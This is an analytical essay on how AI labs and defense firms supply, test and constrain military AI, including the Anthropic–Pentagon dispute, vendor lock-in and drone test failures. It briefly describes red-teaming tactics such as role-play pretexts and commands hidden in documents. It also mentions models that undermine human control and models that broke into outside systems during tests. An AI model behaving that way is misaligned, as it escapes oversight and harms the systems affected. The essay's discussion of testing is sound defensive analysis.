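### Published tests and civilian users

The labs have published more about their safety testing than most companies that sell to armed forces. Google, for example, has a Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures meant to spot dangerous abilities in new models before they can do harm. In a report submitted to the OECD, Google says that it "may use additional external evaluators," but it does not commit to doing so.

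These tests mostly cover dangers other than the ones soldiers face. Google's *Responsible AI* describes a 2025 update to the framework that dealt with stolen models, the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. An army should care about all three, but a model could pass all these tests and still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier.

Anthropic's record shows that outsiders can test a model for secret work. In 2024 it became the first frontier lab to evaluate a model with the Department of Energy in a Top Secret environment. But Anthropic objects that it has never trained or tested Claude for the most dangerous use, lethal autonomous warfare.

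Another difficulty is that the military often gets a different version of a model, so published results for the civilian version can't establish how the military version behaves. Anthropic built models called Claude Gov for national security agencies, and they are less likely to refuse requests about classified documents or military operations. The change is reasonable, since a model that refused to discuss weapons would be of little use to an army, and Anthropic says that Claude Gov still goes through rigorous safety testing. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems.

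The same problem limits the otherwise strong argument from civilian users. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day will show it about 100 times a day, and somebody will probably complain. A military planning tool that answers 1,000 questions a day will take nearly three years, on average, to show it once. Google (2026) says it combines 25 years of experience with users' trust and automated adversarial testing, in which software tries to make a model misbehave.

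This works for faults that civilians run into and can recognize. Someone who asks a chatbot for a train time soon finds out whether the answer was right. Few civilians ask which of two blurred trucks is carrying a missile, and an analyst who asks may never find out whether the answer was correct.

### Money to refuse, and more to lose

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the argument about civilian revenue. The company risked its Pentagon contract by refusing to drop its prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It had already given up "several hundred million dollars," by Amodei's account, when it stopped selling to companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

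The government then threatened Anthropic's civilian business. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also ordered that Anthropic be designated a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier on the finding that its product endangers national security systems. The formal letter was narrower than his announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, because the designation covered Claude only when they used it directly in Pentagon contracts.

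Four days later, Anthropic told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk in the near term. Both statements can be true, since a few large customers may account for much of its revenue and others may leave as a precaution. Civilian sales made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, but they also gave the government more business to threaten.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a refusal in this way. In August, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticizing them. In a separate case on September 25, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable for military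 operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions." Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case. If the ruling stands, other labs will have a good reason not to refuse as Anthropic did.

Civilian revenue may not be enough to keep a lab away from military work. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, found that the enormous cost of developing AI was pushing companies toward the Pentagon, whose contracts can bring in money for years. But refusing military work can also be good for business. Schneier and Sanders think a reputation as the moral AI company was "quite possibly worth the cost of the lost contracts" to Anthropic. They call its stance mostly posturing. A restriction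 adopted for publicity can still protect people, though it is less likely to last if the public loses interest.

### When employees and customers object

Employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but a similar protest failed in April 2026. More than 560 employees signed a letter opposing classified military work and warning that AI systems "do make mistakes," Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported. Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon the same day.

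A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the staff had lost influence because layoffs have weakened tech workers generally, and because after 2018 Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried anyway. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes gathering about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis sent him to two senior policy staff, who he says never gave him an assessment. Turner resigned after Google signed. His account is one-sided, and he admits that readers can't verify what he says about private conversations.

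The campaign did worry the Pentagon. Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and a former official told The New York Times, in a report that Turner quotes, that some in the administration feared Google would "bow out again." This may encourage people who want a restrained supplier, but it will probably concern a general who wants a dependable one, and much of the defense firms' case rests on that concern.

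OpenAI's critics had more success. After the company signed its own deal on February 27, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. By March 2, OpenAI had published new wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The company also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

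Public pressure can change a military contract within days, at least when the supplier has a consumer product that people can stop using. Palantir sells to governments and companies, so individuals have no subscriptions to cancel. But the new wording in OpenAI's contract protects only Americans, and people in the countries where the US military fights have much less influence over the company.

### Promises that did not last

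Until January 2024, OpenAI banned military use of its models. It then removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses but kept a ban on developing weapons. A spokesperson said the old wording had left it unclear whether the company could do national security work that fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. Hays recalls that Altman had once said there were things he would "never do with the Department of Defense." By late 2024, Meta and Anthropic had also opened their models to military work.

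Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The company removed both prohibitions in February 2025. It explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership, and that democracies should lead. Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

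Google promises in its new principles to provide "appropriate human oversight" and respect widely accepted principles of international law, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It also says it will check whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Turner objects that this test is not a principle, because a real one binds a company beforehand, so it can't argue its way out once a project looks attractive. He has a point, because outsiders could tell whether Google had broken its old rule, but only Google can say how it weighed the benefits of a secret project.

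In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, even if no other company paused. It argued that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. That commitment concerned the risks of its own models, not their military use. In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite considerable harm to itself, so a company can keep one commitment while abandoning another.

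The labs can fairly argue that new facts sometimes justify new rules. A promise made in 2018, when few organizations had powerful AI, may achieve less now that many do. However, Google and Anthropic both justified their changes partly by what others were doing, and competition is unlikely to ease soon, so their rules could change again. These commitments lasted only a few years, far less than the decades for which armies keep major systems.

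### Have the labs restrained anyone?

The best evidence of restraint would be a documented case in which a lab's rule, filter or employee stopped a harmful military use that would otherwise have gone ahead. Secrecy makes such cases hard to find, but some partial examples exist.

Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms but withdrew in February 2026. The Next Web reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of resources. OpenAI limited its role to turning spoken commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control and target selection. Both companies declined some weapons work, but xAI also bid, so the Pentagon still had a frontier lab available.

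OpenAI has gone into the most detail about how it would enforce its limits. It runs its own "safety stack," which includes programs called classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. This plan would give the company a better chance of noticing misuse than a usage policy alone. But this account comes from OpenAI, which has published only part of the contract.

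Google has less control. Its contract requires it to help change safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract says the AI "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) adds that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. A Google spokesperson called the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security."

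It is unclear how much of the military's use even Anthropic could see. One source told Axios that the company could see enough to be confident that the military followed its policies, while another doubted it. In court, Anthropic stressed that its usage policy gave it no special ability to oversee or second-guess military operations. That helped answer the charge that it might interfere in a war, but it also weakens the claim that the policy restrained anyone.

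Anthropic's prohibitions also don't cover most of what happens in a war. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* accuses the United States of using Claude to commit war crimes in Iran by approving AI-generated targets en masse. Whether or not the accusation is right, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent such mass approvals, because a person who approves hundreds of targets after barely looking at them still formally makes the decision.

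A refusal by one lab has little effect if others will take its place, as they did when the Pentagon replaced Claude. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms OpenAI had negotiated. Two months later, Google signed a contract that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, described to Nolan as "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

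## The case that the state must hold control, whoever supplies

Supporters of the defense firms count on a company's loyalty and supporters of the labs count on its restraint, but a company can lose either after a change of owner or a bad year. Some officials and critics therefore care less about what kind of company a military buys from than about whether the military's own staff can inspect, change and replace the product. Staff who can do all three can cope with an unreliable supplier of either kind.

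People who take this view disagree about what control requires. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wants several interchangeable vendors, none of which can veto a military operation. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own technical expertise, starting with the data systems that military AI depends on.

### Several vendors and no veto

Michael traces his view to the contracts he read when he took charge of the Pentagon's AI work. He told the *Ruthless* podcast that he found 25 pages of restrictions, which he understood to rule out using AI to manage a battle or even to defend against a missile attack. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) printed the transcript, in which Michael recalls asking Anthropic about a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave him two minutes to respond, and says its staff told him to call them. He admits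 that the company denies this, and the hosts were plainly on his side. But his main point doesn't depend on that meeting, because an officer with two minutes to respond can't call a supplier for permission.

A supplier's usage policy could complicate military planning in much the same way as countries' limits on their own troops did in Afghanistan. Salamander, a military blogger, draws this comparison from a tour at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul, where planners had to work around those limits. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers, of whom only 100 could go on combat missions.

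Michael's answer is to have other suppliers ready. He said the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on Anthropic when the dispute began and needed time to bring others in. He also fears being stuck with a lab that has fallen behind, because, he told Vincent, the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week." Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) noted that when the Pentagon announced its eight suppliers for classified networks in May, it presented the multi-vendor approach partly as a way to avoid lock-in. A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier costs so much that it stays even though it would prefer another.

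### Rebuilding public expertise

Toh and Mullins think the problem is much older than AI. During the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry produced weapons, including prices, wages and the allocation of scarce materials. Starting in the late 1970s, and faster over the next two decades, the government handed technology development to private companies, and in doing so lost much of its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases.

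Officials expected competition to make weapons cheaper and better, but competition shrank. At a Pentagon dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry warned executives to prepare for deep cuts. Mergers then reduced more than 75 defense companies to five large ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. Toh and Mullins say costs did not fall.

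They believe the Pentagon is repeating the mistake with AI, because it mostly rents the technology and so has little ability to oversee the models, algorithms and data flows behind its decisions. They would still let it buy commercial products, but they want public employees who can build, maintain and check the most important parts, above all the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence.

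Michael wants military leaders to have freedom of action, while Toh and Mullins want democratic control over the use of force. A Pentagon with five interchangeable labs and secret contracts would largely satisfy Michael but not Toh and Mullins, because neither the public nor the department's own engineers would know much more about how the systems work.

### How a military becomes dependent

An analyst using Maven Smart System labeled the truck under the trees as a possible missile launcher. Suppose the army wants the yellow box around the truck to show how confident the vision model is. The army's own programmers can make the change if it has the source code and the right to alter it. With only a license to use the software, the army depends on the owner, who may charge for the work or put other customers first.

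An army that changes AI suppliers can keep its drone footage but may lose the work people have done on it. The platform stores that work, such as an analyst's confirmation of a truck sighting, a link to an intercepted radio call and a record of the truck's earlier stops. If only the supplier's software can read these records and the links between them, the army will have to rebuild them. Its ability to switch without this loss therefore depends on whether the license guarantees an export that another company's software can use.

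Control of a language model also depends on who holds its weights, the numbers set during training. A lab that rents out a model usually keeps the weights, so the military can't keep running the model if the lab withdraws it. The military can hold its own copy of an open-weight model, but it may lack the people to improve it.

Control also includes deciding when the software changes. A supplier that controls updates can fix a security hole overnight, but it can also change how the model describes a vehicle it can't clearly identify, and earlier tests may then no longer apply. An army that controls the schedule can keep the old version until it has tested the new one, though the old version's faults remain until then.

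Each of these dependencies adds to the cost of leaving a supplier. If leaving a platform would cost an army $300 million, and a competitor offered an equally good one for $100 million a year over five years, the current supplier could charge up to $160 million a year before the army would save money by switching. For the same reason, the army may put up with faults that it would not accept from a supplier it could easily drop.

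### Owning the platform and renting the model

Taxpayers funded the development of Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. The general model labs also own what they supply, so the Pentagon's formal position looks much the same with either type of supplier.

In practice, a language model is easier to replace than the platform around it. The model receives text and returns text, so another can do the same job once engineers have adjusted the instructions and connections. The platform holds the data, the users' permissions, the links to sensors and the screens that thousands of people have learned to use. Toh and Mullins complain that the military has sometimes relied so heavily on one vendor that it has little room to pursue better or more secure platforms. They link to a report about a custom Navy cloud that could not leave Microsoft's Azure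 without a rebuild.

The multi-vendor policy gives limited protection because it mostly addresses the model layer. Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, for unrelated reasons. The chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. But if they all run inside one platform that has a 2 percent chance of becoming unavailable, that chance rises to about 2.1 percent, and adding a fourth lab would hardly change it.

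The policy may even strengthen Palantir, because its software lets customers switch between labs and becomes more valuable as switching gets easier. Stan reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said customers' ability to choose and switch models has been driving the company's commercial growth.

A buyer that pays for a product's development can bargain for more than a license, and it has the most bargaining power before it depends on the product. Public funding doesn't automatically entitle the public to own the result, though, and Palantir can reasonably defend owning its software. The military's older systems were often worse, and a company that owns its software has a strong reason to keep improving it.

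Anyone who takes state control seriously should therefore worry more about a platform firm than about a lab, at least in Maven. The risk depends mostly on what a company supplies rather than on its character, so a defense firm would pose less risk if it sold a small, replaceable program, and a lab would pose more if it became the platform.

### Leaving Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a rare natural experiment in replacing a supplier. In February, officials expected the replacement to be difficult. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one conceded that rival labs were "just behind" in specialized government applications, which would make Claude hard to replace quickly. A senior official predicted "an enormous pain" in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

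PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's March 3 supply chain risk designation also came with a six-month phase-out.

Many users did not want to switch. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* said buying another model was the smaller part of the job. Claude was built into tools for software development, analysis and internal automation, so staff would have to retrain tools, rebuild connections and revalidate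 the systems that relied on it.

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June. On September 10, about a week after the six months ended, Michael said the move was roughly 90 percent complete and would be finished by the end of the month.

The move is probably complete in Maven, since both Michael and Sankar say so and Palantir runs the platform. The evidence for other classified systems is weaker. Michael did not say whether the 90 percent referred to programs, users or the amount of work, and he gave a target date for the remaining 10 percent. Sankar's company, Palantir, does not run every system that used Claude.

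Even so, the military replaced a model inside a working platform much faster than the 18 months some users had feared. This is good evidence for Michael's approach, but the circumstances helped. The department had half a year's notice and a presidential order, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Rival labs also had time to improve their models. The approach would face a much harder test if a supplier shut off access overnight during a war.

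The migration left Maven Smart System itself in place, with the same data and screens. To learn whether the Pentagon could leave Palantir, officials would have to move one headquarters' data and daily work to a competitor's platform and measure how long the move took and what the staff lost.

It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone retested safety. The 18-month estimate included revalidating the systems around Claude, but the Pentagon moved most of the work in about six months. The users may have overestimated the job, or officials may have shortened the checks. Michael's published remarks are about how much users like the new models and how fast the models run, so they don't show which explanation is right.

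A replacement model can be as accurate overall as the old one and still cause new mistakes. Suppose the old model tended to label a blurred vehicle "possibly a launcher" and the new one labels it "a launcher." An analyst used to the old model's hedged labels may read the new label as much stronger evidence than it is. Testers would need to watch analysts working with both models, because comparing the models alone could miss the problem.

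### What the vendors compete on

Having several vendors makes it harder for one company to stop the military from doing something lawful, but also from doing something dangerous. Suppose four labs offer equally good models, and one insists that a person examine every target. The Pentagon loses little by dropping that lab, so the lab has to relax its rule or give up the contract.

The talks in early 2026 followed this pattern. Axios reported that Hegseth was demanding unrestricted access with "no questions asked," while three other labs debated internally what terms to accept. Anthropic refused and lost its place, and Google later signed a contract that appears weaker than OpenAI's.

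Michael thinks the policy should work this way, with elected leaders and the law limiting the military, not companies. His argument is serious, since nobody voted for a lab's executives. But it works only if the law covers the danger and someone enforces it. If Congress hasn't made rules for a new use of AI, a contract that permits any lawful use also permits that one.

The government can also pressure suppliers by excluding them, and that threat isn't limited to labs. After an appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation, 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors," according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. If they are right, a drone maker could hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its product isn't ready for a mission.

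Competition does not have to lower standards. If the Pentagon scored bidders on harmful errors and paid safer bidders more, labs would have a reason to compete on safety. So far, the public dispute has been almost entirely about what the military is permitted to do with AI.

The Pentagon also can't assume that it will always have several good vendors. The mergers after 1993 took place in an industry that had once had dozens of competitors, while only a few companies train leading models today. To preserve real alternatives, the department would have to keep giving work to the second- and third-best labs, even when officers would prefer to use only the best.

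### The price of public capacity

Toh and Mullins admit that their plan would be inefficient at first and have large upfront costs. The government would have to compete with the labs and defense firms for engineers, then keep them long enough to understand systems that change every few months. Those jobs could also be frustrating. An anonymous official complained that work takes far longer on government systems than with a private Claude subscription.

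The government can gain useful control without training a rival to ChatGPT. It could start by owning the format of its data, keeping its own set of secret test questions, and employing people who can read a supplier's code. Germany's procurement office took a step in this direction when it obtained the source code of Helsing's MissionOSBw.

The cost looks more manageable compared with what the Pentagon already spends. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that nine notable AI companies had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their defense work in the last fiscal year. One percent of that, $58 million, would pay for about 190 engineers at an assumed $300,000 each. They could not rebuild Maven, but they could examine it much more closely than an office without such staff could.

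The government may find it harder to hire independent officials than expert ones. According to the Bulletin, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, came from Anduril. Sankar is one of four technology executives who were sworn into an Army innovation corps. People with this experience may ask suppliers better questions, but they may also be slow to conclude that the government should do without a company they know well.

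The Pentagon's push for speed also makes control harder. Hegseth has favored Other Transaction Authority agreements, contracts that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. These agreements help small companies win work they could not have won through the normal process, but one expert told the Bulletin that they also suit sweetheart deals. Officials in a hurry are also less likely to insist on source code, usable data exports or a tested exit plan.

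Public ownership would not by itself make a system safe. Government engineers can overlook a faulty label too, and a ministry that owns everything has no outside supplier to object to how it uses the system. The case for state control is therefore strongest where someone outside the ministry, such as a legislature, can find out what the ministry is doing.

### A Senate bill on frontier models

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would give the Pentagon more information about its AI suppliers. The 18-page bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The secretary would also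 publish voluntary guidance.

Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted, which would be useful after a year in which several labs' models broke into outside systems during tests. Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

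Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior, starting when they discover that the problem is "material," meaning important enough to report. A company could therefore delay a report by spending weeks deciding whether strange behavior meets that standard.

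Of the bill's two sponsors, Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful technology without "commonsense guardrails," while Banks talks mainly about adversaries stealing it. The bill's title and most of its reporting duties fit Banks's concern better. A lab could protect its weights and report everything on time but still supply a model that makes errors, such as misidentifying trucks.

The $100 million threshold would probably exclude startups such as Smack Technologies, whose latest contract is worth up to $7.5 million. The labs' 2025 contracts had ceilings of $200 million, so whether they meet the threshold might depend on whether the final rules count ceilings or actual spending. Palantir's Maven contract is large enough, but duties about model weights and training suit a lab better than a company that owns a platform.

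The bill would help the Pentagon inspect what it buys, but it would not provide source code, usable data exports or a replacement. It was still a proposal in the Senate when Vincent reported on it on October 8. Even if Congress had passed it that day, the Pentagon's rules would not have been due until April 2027.

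## How weapons software and general models are tested

The Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, but the military would still need to test whether their products work. Defense firms' products go through a testing system that armed forces built for weapons, which starts with written requirements and eventually has soldiers try the product in a mock battle. General model labs do most of their own testing, usually before they know how a customer will use the model, and publish some of the results.

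### From written requirement to mock battle

Before anyone tests the software for a drone that has to find missile launchers, officers write down what the software must do. They might require it to find a launcher under trees on at least 90 percent of passes while an enemy jams the satellite signal. Testers can check a requirement this specific, but the officers can leave things out. If nobody thought of water tankers, the software can meet the requirement and still label every tanker a launcher.

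Engineers then run the software in a simulator, where it can fly thousands of missions overnight and crash without destroying an aircraft. Simulation helps find rare combinations of events, such as a gust of wind just as the camera fails. But if the simulated jamming is weaker than real jamming, every simulated flight contains the same error, and running more flights will not reveal it.

Developmental trials come next, with real aircraft on a test range. The manufacturer and the military office buying the drone usually run them, and their engineers stay nearby to fix what breaks. That saves time, but the people at the controls know the system far better than its eventual users will, so an engineer may work around a confusing screen without noticing the problem.

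In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system under realistic conditions, preferably against other troops playing the enemy, and an organization separate from the buyers judges the results. Each military service has its own test teams. The Pentagon's test office (formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) sits above them, setting policy and overseeing the testing of major programs, as *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* explains.

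Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failed tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The office reports directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, which makes it harder for officers who want a weapon to hide a bad test result.

Operational tests also have limits. They are short because they are expensive, and the mock enemy can use only tactics that somebody has already thought of. They also tend to come late, when a fault costs more to fix. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and to test in repeated rounds with continuous input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. By August 2026 it had not addressed any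 of them, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office.

### How a lab tests a model

A lab can't write a complete list of requirements for a model that answers questions about anything, so it tests samples of what the model might do. The simplest method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the lab can score. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare. But a model can score misleadingly well if its training data included similar questions, and the score may reflect what the model knows rather than how it behaves, as with EdgeRunner AI's military test sets.

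In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model misbehave. A tester might pose as a novelist to get instructions for a weapon, or hide a command in a document that the model will read. Hidden commands are a serious concern for an army because its analysts feed models captured papers and web pages that an enemy may have written. Red-teaming is good at finding such weaknesses, but it gives little idea of how common they are. An enemy with a year to search may also find weaknesses that a team missed in two weeks.

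The lab then usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the results and some known faults. Outsiders can check the lab's reasoning and sometimes repeat its tests. However, the lab chooses what to include, and the card may describe a civilian version of the model that differs from the one the military gets.

To work on a government network, the model also needs security approval. Officials examine the system that will host it, including where it stores data, who can access it and how it keeps intruders out. These checks are worthwhile, but a chatbot on a secure server can still give false information, such as reporting a bridge that doesn't exist.

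None of these steps requires a test of how tired analysts use the model in a mock battle, though a military can add one itself.

### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

If a drone has a chance *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials, its chance of completing them all without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, the conventional threshold. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would be less likely than that. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

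After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the drone fails less than once in 100 trials. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high, because software that labels 1,000 vehicles a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes about one mistake a day.

Each failure increases the number of trials needed. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 6.3/*n* with two, so a tester who sees two failures needs roughly 6,300 trials to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000.

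Running 3,000 test flights at ten a day takes ten months, while a lab can put 3,000 questions to a model in an afternoon. This speed is an advantage only if the trials resemble the system's later use, because otherwise the bound they put on its failure rate is not valid. The trials may differ from that use in several ways.

Software updates are one problem, because the bound applies only to the version tested. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reported that the Army planned to develop its new command network for three weeks, put the software in the field, take feedback and start again. If testers ran 20 trials a day, they would have about 420 before the next version arrived, enough to bound the current version's failure rate at roughly 1 in 140. They could add results from older versions only if they were confident that the update had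 changed nothing important.

How far earlier test results can be trusted after an update depends on what was updated. A patch to a drone's battery software probably won't affect its camera software, but retraining a language model can change its answers on any subject. Each update therefore puts more of a general model lab's earlier test results in doubt than it would for a defense firm, even if the defense firm updates its products more often.

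Changed conditions are a bigger problem for defense firms, whose products have to work in bad weather while an enemy tries to defeat them. Suppose a drone flies 3,000 times without failing, but only 60 of those flights are under jamming. The upper bound on its failure rate under jamming is 3/60, or 1 in 20. If the enemy starts jamming everywhere, the other 2,940 flights hardly matter. The Pentagon sometimes tests for this. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) described a trial near Fort Wainwright in Alaska, where attack drones from a handful of companies had to navigate and hit targets despite jamming.

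A general model is also hard to test because nobody can say what a fair sample of its future inputs would be. Officers will ask it about fuel, law, Farsi grammar and the habits of a particular militia. Answering 3,000 test questions without an error bounds the model's error rate only for similar questions. Asking one question 3,000 times mostly shows how consistently the model answers that question.

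Tests also count only the failures that graders notice. A drone crash is obvious, but graders may miss that a well-written summary omits the one important sentence. If they miss half of a model's harmful errors, 3,000 apparently clean answers put an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the true rate, instead of 1 in 1,000.

The 3/*n* rule is therefore more useful for a defense firm's narrow product than for a general model, provided the firm runs enough trials in the right conditions. A general model lab can run far more trials, but it has more trouble determining which uses those trials represent.

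### Anduril's shortcut

Anduril and General Atomics took different approaches to the first flights of their drone wingmen. General Atomics had people fly its aircraft remotely, as it does with every new design, to collect better data and reduce risk. Anduril wanted its drone to take off and land at the push of a button from the first flight, which the company said would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*).

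Anduril's approach makes some sense because, if the finished aircraft will fly itself, flights with a remote pilot test a way of flying that customers may never use. But if something goes wrong on a first flight, engineers want to know quickly whether the wing or the software caused the problem, which is easier if they haven't introduced both at once.

The claim covered only a drone following a flight path that engineers had planned, with people on the ground overseeing it. The drone's ability to land on its own doesn't show that its software can tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one when both are maneuvering. Anduril could skip a stage of remote flying this way, but it would still need many flights to measure how often the software fails in combat. The Air Force chose both companies in June 2026, so neither company's method kept it from winning the contract.

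### Falling drones and stalled boats

In November 2025, an Air Force plane released one of Anduril's Altius drones, which can do surveillance or carry munitions, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to the ground in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* took these details from an Air Force test summary. On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

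Shannon Prior, a spokesperson for Anduril, called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. She gave no details of the results, and Reuters couldn't find out how many Altius flights had failed. If the two crashes were the only ones in 2,000 hours, the best estimate of the crash rate would be one per 1,000 hours, with a 95 percent upper bound of about one per 320. Anduril could answer its critics much better by publishing the number of flights and failures for the current version.

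Anduril also argued in a blog post that failures are "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process." The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* quotes its founder, Palmer Luckey, as writing on X, "We aren't going to change." Anduril has a good point about developmental trials, because a company that never crashes a prototype is probably not pushing it very hard, and it is better to lose a drone in testing than in battle.

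This defense is weaker for products already used in a war. Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where they performed poorly against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming and that Ghost X, an updated model that addressed the faults, had reached the front in December 2023.

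One of Anduril's Ghost X drones crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem that it says it has fixed. An Army spokesman said the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold. The exercise served the purpose of an operational test, since soldiers found a limit that could have surprised them in a winter war.

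Anduril's software has also failed at sea. In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice when boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) is the original report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post, quotes it at length. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen boats stopped. Crews towed them ashore through the night, finishing at nine the next morning.

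A motionless boat can endanger the vessels around it, even though stopping is often sensible when a machine's software can't resolve a situation. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. A follow-up report is more worrying for a buyer. Navy personnel wrote in it that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added their own warnings. Testers decide what to try partly from what the supplier tells them, so a misleading description can lead them to plan the wrong tests.

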